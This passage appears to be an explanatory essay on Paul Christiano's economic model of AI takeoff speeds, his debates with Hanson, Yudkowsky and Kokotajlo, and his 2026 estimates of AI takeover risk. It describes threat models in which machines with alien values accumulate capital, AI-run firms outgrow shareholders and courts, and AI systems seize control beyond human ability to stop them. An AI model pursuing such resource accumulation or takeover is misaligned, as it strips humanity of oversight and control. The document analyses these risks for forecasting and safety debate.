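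They still think redistribution would be politically easier than it is today, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. Christiano reached the opposite conclusion because he assumed that machines would vote. Political power would then follow the number of machines, and therefore wealth, so the majority would gain nothing from taxing the rich. But if only people can vote, and most of them own very little, they have a strong reason to tax the owners. The case for permanent shares therefore depends heavily on a law giving machines the vote, which people could refuse to pass.

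### Machines with goals of their own

The owners in the naive model don't have to be human, which connects Christiano's argument about wealth to his prediction about values. He wrote that the transition to machine intelligence might first shift much of the influence to "machines with alien values" and then fix its distribution in place.

Christiano used PepsiCo as an example. Today the company is a group of people legally obliged to act in the interest of other people. He said it would be surprising, "though not unthinkable", if it controlled 30% of the world's resources and pursued a corporate mission that no human cared about. Automated management makes this easier to imagine. A company run by machines could sell things people want, with profit as its only goal, and use the profit to expand. Society might insist that it seek profit only where this benefits people, but Christiano thought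 that sounded complicated and made no confident prediction either way.

Christiano doubted that people could stay in charge with the help of AI assistants as the economy grew. If 7 billion people had to supervise the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, each would be responsible for a thousand, and a tenfold expansion would raise that to ten thousand. Unsupervised machines would outnumber the closely supervised ones and do better work.

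Christiano did not expect much resistance to machines controlling resources. He thought most people don't much care whether the holders of resources share their long-term values. Machines could also make a plausible case for equal moral standing, and an increasingly tolerant society would hesitate to take away their property or rights. Christiano warned that this tolerance is a human preference, which machines would not automatically share. The result could be a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential without any particular disaster, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "whimper" rather than a "bang".

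In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson describes a simple way this could happen. An AI that uses up resources has to be paid for, and under some property rules it could save part of its earnings, until AIs together control most capital. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay makes the related argument that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which AIs will understand better than human investors do, and expects the human share to fall to roughly zero. If so, owning some machines at the start would not protect people for long.

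Hanson was skeptical of Christiano's version. In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*, he argued that larger and more complex systems usually have more trouble preserving their values, coordinating their parts and replacing old designs. He suspected that Christiano expected the opposite of AI only because he was thinking of it abstractly, as something "very smart" and therefore better at everything. This is a serious objection to permanent shares, whoever holds them, because a machine manager whose values drift is no better than a human heir. It is less reassuring about the risk of machines with alien values, since machines could acquire such values through drift.

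Hanson also thought the law could protect people. He was answering another post, in which Christiano imagined companies run by AI systems trained to maximize profit. Christiano worried that these companies would become more powerful than their shareholders and the police, and that nobody had a ready way to make an AI represent what shareholders want. Hanson replied that, unless one system leaps far ahead of the rest, courts and governments will have AI about as capable as the companies' own. He wrote that you might not trust such a company to run your charity, but you could trust it to pay a return on your investment. His answer depends on the courts' AI systems doing what the courts intend, and Christiano's worry applies to those systems too.

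## How the growth argument became a view of AI takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by length, with fast ones lasting minutes to days and slow ones lasting decades or centuries. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* defined the terms by world output instead. Takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

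A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely quick by today's standards. A one-year doubling means growth of 100%. For a takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, any one-year doubling would fall inside a four-year period in which output at least doubled, and no takeoff could be fast.

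### Why Christiano expected a slow takeoff

Christiano argued that people can usually build a somewhat worse version of a machine before they build the best one, and that a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still have almost as much effect on growth and military strength. Weaker AI should therefore be able to raise output by perhaps 50% a year before stronger AI can double it in a year. He expected the gap between the two to last years, rather than months or decades.

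Christiano argued that competition makes the first premise more likely. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profited from spending half as much on a less capable AI that would still transform the world. He thought the history of technology supported this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

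Christiano described slow takeoff as the view that AI will have a larger impact sooner. Both camps expect superintelligent AI to change everything, but they disagree about what the world will look like just before it arrives. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have already transformed the economy by then, while in a fast one, life is fairly normal until growth jumps from 3% a year to a vastly higher rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long argued for fast takeoff, objected that this comparison holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later, so counting from today, they expect the big effects later too.

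Christiano still thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, was very likely. But he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, so the explosion would build up over several years.

His earlier work on hyperbolic growth points the same way. On a hyperbolic curve, output is proportional to T^(−1/B), where T is the number of years left until the equation reaches infinity. The first one-year doubling begins when

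T = 1/(1 − 2^(−B))

With B at 0.5, T is then 3.4 years. Four years earlier it was 7.4, so output has grown by a factor of (7.4/3.4)², or about 4.7, far more than the doubling a slow takeoff requires. The same calculation gives a slow takeoff for any B up to 2, and the historical estimates are between 0.5 and 0.75. A fast takeoff would therefore break sharply from the old curve. But if growth starts at today's 3%, the curve doesn't reach its first one-year doubling for more than 60 years, so a much earlier takeoff would also break from it.

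### A worked example

One critic argued that even gradual progress in AI might not show up in world output until the last moment. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year.

Suppose human output grows 3% a year. When the first one-year doubling begins, let human output be 1 and AI output be A. A year later, AI output has tripled and the total is 1.03 + 3A. This must equal 2(1 + A), so A is 0.97 and the starting total is 1.97. Four years before the doubling began, human output was 0.89 and AI output was 0.97/81, or 0.012, for a total of 0.90. Output grew about 2.2-fold in those four years, so takeoff is slow.

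The result depends on how fast AI output grows.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output compared with human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 5-fold | 32% | 1.5-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is at about 3.2-fold annual growth in AI output. Even if growth were slower than that, there would be little warning in the economic statistics. If AI output triples each year, total output grows by 6%, 10%, 23% and 52% over four years, then doubles in the fifth. At the start, AI produces little more than 1% as much as people do.

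Christiano thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year when he wrote this, which would make takeoff fast in the simple model. He expected the real takeoff to be slower than the model suggests, partly because AI and people are complements for now. Work that still needs people therefore holds back the final jump. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's trouble with long tasks would alone make takeoff clearly slow. Another participant replied that complementarity was too weak to matter.

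By then Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of the increase was for cases close to the boundary with slow takeoff. He put the probability of a really abrupt jump below 10%, and that estimate had been falling.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of *Takeoff speeds* and then argued with Christiano about it in a live chat, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a technology can be nearly complete and still have almost no effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have but far less than a tenth of the impact on the world, and that nobody can point to an earlier company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has 10% of its value.

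He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each split atom causes an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction shrinks to almost nothing over 10,000 rounds, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Because a tiny design improvement can turn the first case into the second, a system just below the threshold would give little warning of what the next one could do.

Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees in 2018. He argued that evolution never selected them for doing science or building technology, so a small change to their brains could make them much better at both. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so they would find such a change early. Yudkowsky responded that human evolution still proves that small changes in design can unlock a huge range of abilities. It does prove that this is possible, but it is weak evidence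 about the AI industry, because it was a single jump in a process that didn't select for technological ability.

Christiano replied to the chain reaction argument that AI would pass human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. Each doubling of research speed might then take half as long as the last, as in his 2014 story. He saw no reason for AI to still be contributing little when it was about to double its abilities in ten seconds. His reply is strong if research speeds up smoothly, which Yudkowsky doubted.

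They also disagreed about where breakthroughs come from. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be an odd prototype built outside the main flow of investment, like the Wright brothers' airplane. Christiano thought this happened mostly in fields where few people were trying. In his view, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a big leap because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He thought that with huge sums going into AI, somebody would already have taken the easy gains. He admitted that he would move toward Yudkowsky's position if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

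Yudkowsky's next objection was that regulation would keep the effects of moderately powerful AI from showing up in economic statistics. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer, and faster design would not speed up approval. Cheap robot builders would not help much where the law blocks new houses. Christiano answered that the economy could still make more solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and data centers, among other things. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

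Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay on trend, growing about 5% a year, until a sudden catastrophe killed everyone. The two men looked for something to bet on. Christiano considered it very likely that output would grow 10% in some year before any such disaster, and suggested betting on that. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, but he could only win such a bet after the world had ended.

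Christiano and Yudkowsky found a more practical test in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Christiano at first gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. This supports Yudkowsky's forecast about AI's abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about economic output, since Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

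### Whether output is the right measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted that output might speed up gradually but thought it was the wrong thing to watch. For safety, he focused instead on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The AI abilities that bring about this point differ from those that speed up growth, and they take a different amount of time to have an effect. An AI might need years to spread through the economy but much less time to neutralize its opponents.

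Kokotajlo used European colonialism as a historical parallel. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not really pick up until around 1850, so anyone watching only output would have noticed the shift in power 150 years late. The parallel shows that power can shift before output accelerates, though Kokotajlo warned against relying on it heavily. He preferred to judge takeoff by things like whether smaller accidents come first, how many groups have powerful AI, and how well people understand the danger.

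According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He thought companies could develop AI products much faster than older technologies, so they could put each system to work in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

Measured output can also barely reflect large differences in what AI can do if something important stays expensive. Suppose AI makes the goods that account for half the cost of a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. The same money now buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. A further thousandfold drop in the price of those goods would raise that to only 2.0 times as many.

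Kokotajlo was also the contact for a historical check, AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It tested whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Christiano had said he chose the four-to-one ratio to describe growth more abrupt than any in history, and he conceded that this "was wrong". He suspected better data would make both jumps look less abrupt. Garfinkel's criticism of ancient population figures gives some support to that suspicion, but it also makes the data weaker evidence for either side.

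In a later report on takeoff speeds, in which he thanks Christiano for feedback, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by what AI could do instead of by economic output. He estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his central estimate as about three years, with AI much smarter than humans within another year. Assuming human-level AI arrives this century, Davidson gave a 25% chance that the transition would take less than a year and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

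Davidson also disliked the term "slow takeoff", because progress can be continuous and still frighteningly fast. Unlike output, his measure can include AI that companies haven't yet put to use, but it is harder to check because somebody has to judge what AI could do.

### The definition in late 2026

World output still grows roughly 3% a year, so there is no sign yet of the four-year doubling. Whether it can still happen before output first doubles in a single year depends mainly on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to cause that faster doubling.

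Kokotajlo had argued that if human-level AI arrives in 2030, a slow takeoff would have output doubling during 2029 alone, after an earlier doubling from 2025 to 2028. He saw no sign of this and concluded that takeoff would probably be fast. Christiano saw the same conflict but concluded mostly that human-level AI was further away.

Kokotajlo also reported that Christiano expected a fast takeoff if such AI came within ten years. Kokotajlo was paraphrasing several conversations, and he asked Christiano to correct the paraphrase if it was unfair. It fits Christiano's own statements. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his prediction would have failed if AI were building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, by 2025. He later called very short timelines the most realistic reason to expect a fast takeoff.

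In 2023 Christiano argued that growing AI revenue was evidence for the slow view. He took fast takeoff to mean that AI's yearly revenue might stop anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before the explosion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Revenue had already passed two of those steps, reaching about $1 billion. The chance of getting that far was only two-thirds under the fast view but practically 100% under the slow view, so the odds should move toward slow by a factor of 1.5. If revenue reached $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

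The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that his belief in fast takeoff did not imply any prediction about the revenue of today's systems, because he expected the decisive AI to work differently. Christiano's numbers do depend on a range he picked for his opponents. Rapid revenue growth also counts against his view, because if AI improves quickly enough, there is no time for a four-year doubling.

By early 2025 others in the debate were making that argument. One offered to bet at two-to-one odds against Christiano's prediction, because AI was becoming more capable much faster than it was adding economic value. Another wrote that superintelligence seemed only a few years away, which left weaker systems too little time to double the economy.

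Christiano's timelines have become much shorter. In his 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

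In November he went further in the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, where he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) brought this warning to a wider audience. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and even the US president would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military.

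A few days later, Patel (2026) introduced a new interview, *Paul Christiano*, with a more specific estimate. If nothing slows progress, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He put the risk of an actual takeover in that year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

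These forecasts leave very little time for a slow takeoff before superintelligence. For a four-year doubling to finish by November 2029, it must have started in November 2025. If output grew 3% in the first year, it has to grow about 25% in each of the next three. The rest of Christiano's 2018 view has held up better. He expected strange things to be happening already when extremely powerful AI arrived, and in Toronto he called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming".

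His new probabilities concern what AI can do and who is in control, so they do not translate directly into a forecast for output. Superintelligence might appear in 2027 and still need years to build factories and power plants. If output then grew 20% a year for four years, doubling over that period, before it first doubled in a single year, takeoff would be slow by the 2018 definition, even if people had lost control at the start. Christiano had expected the four-year doubling to come while people could still act on it as a warning.
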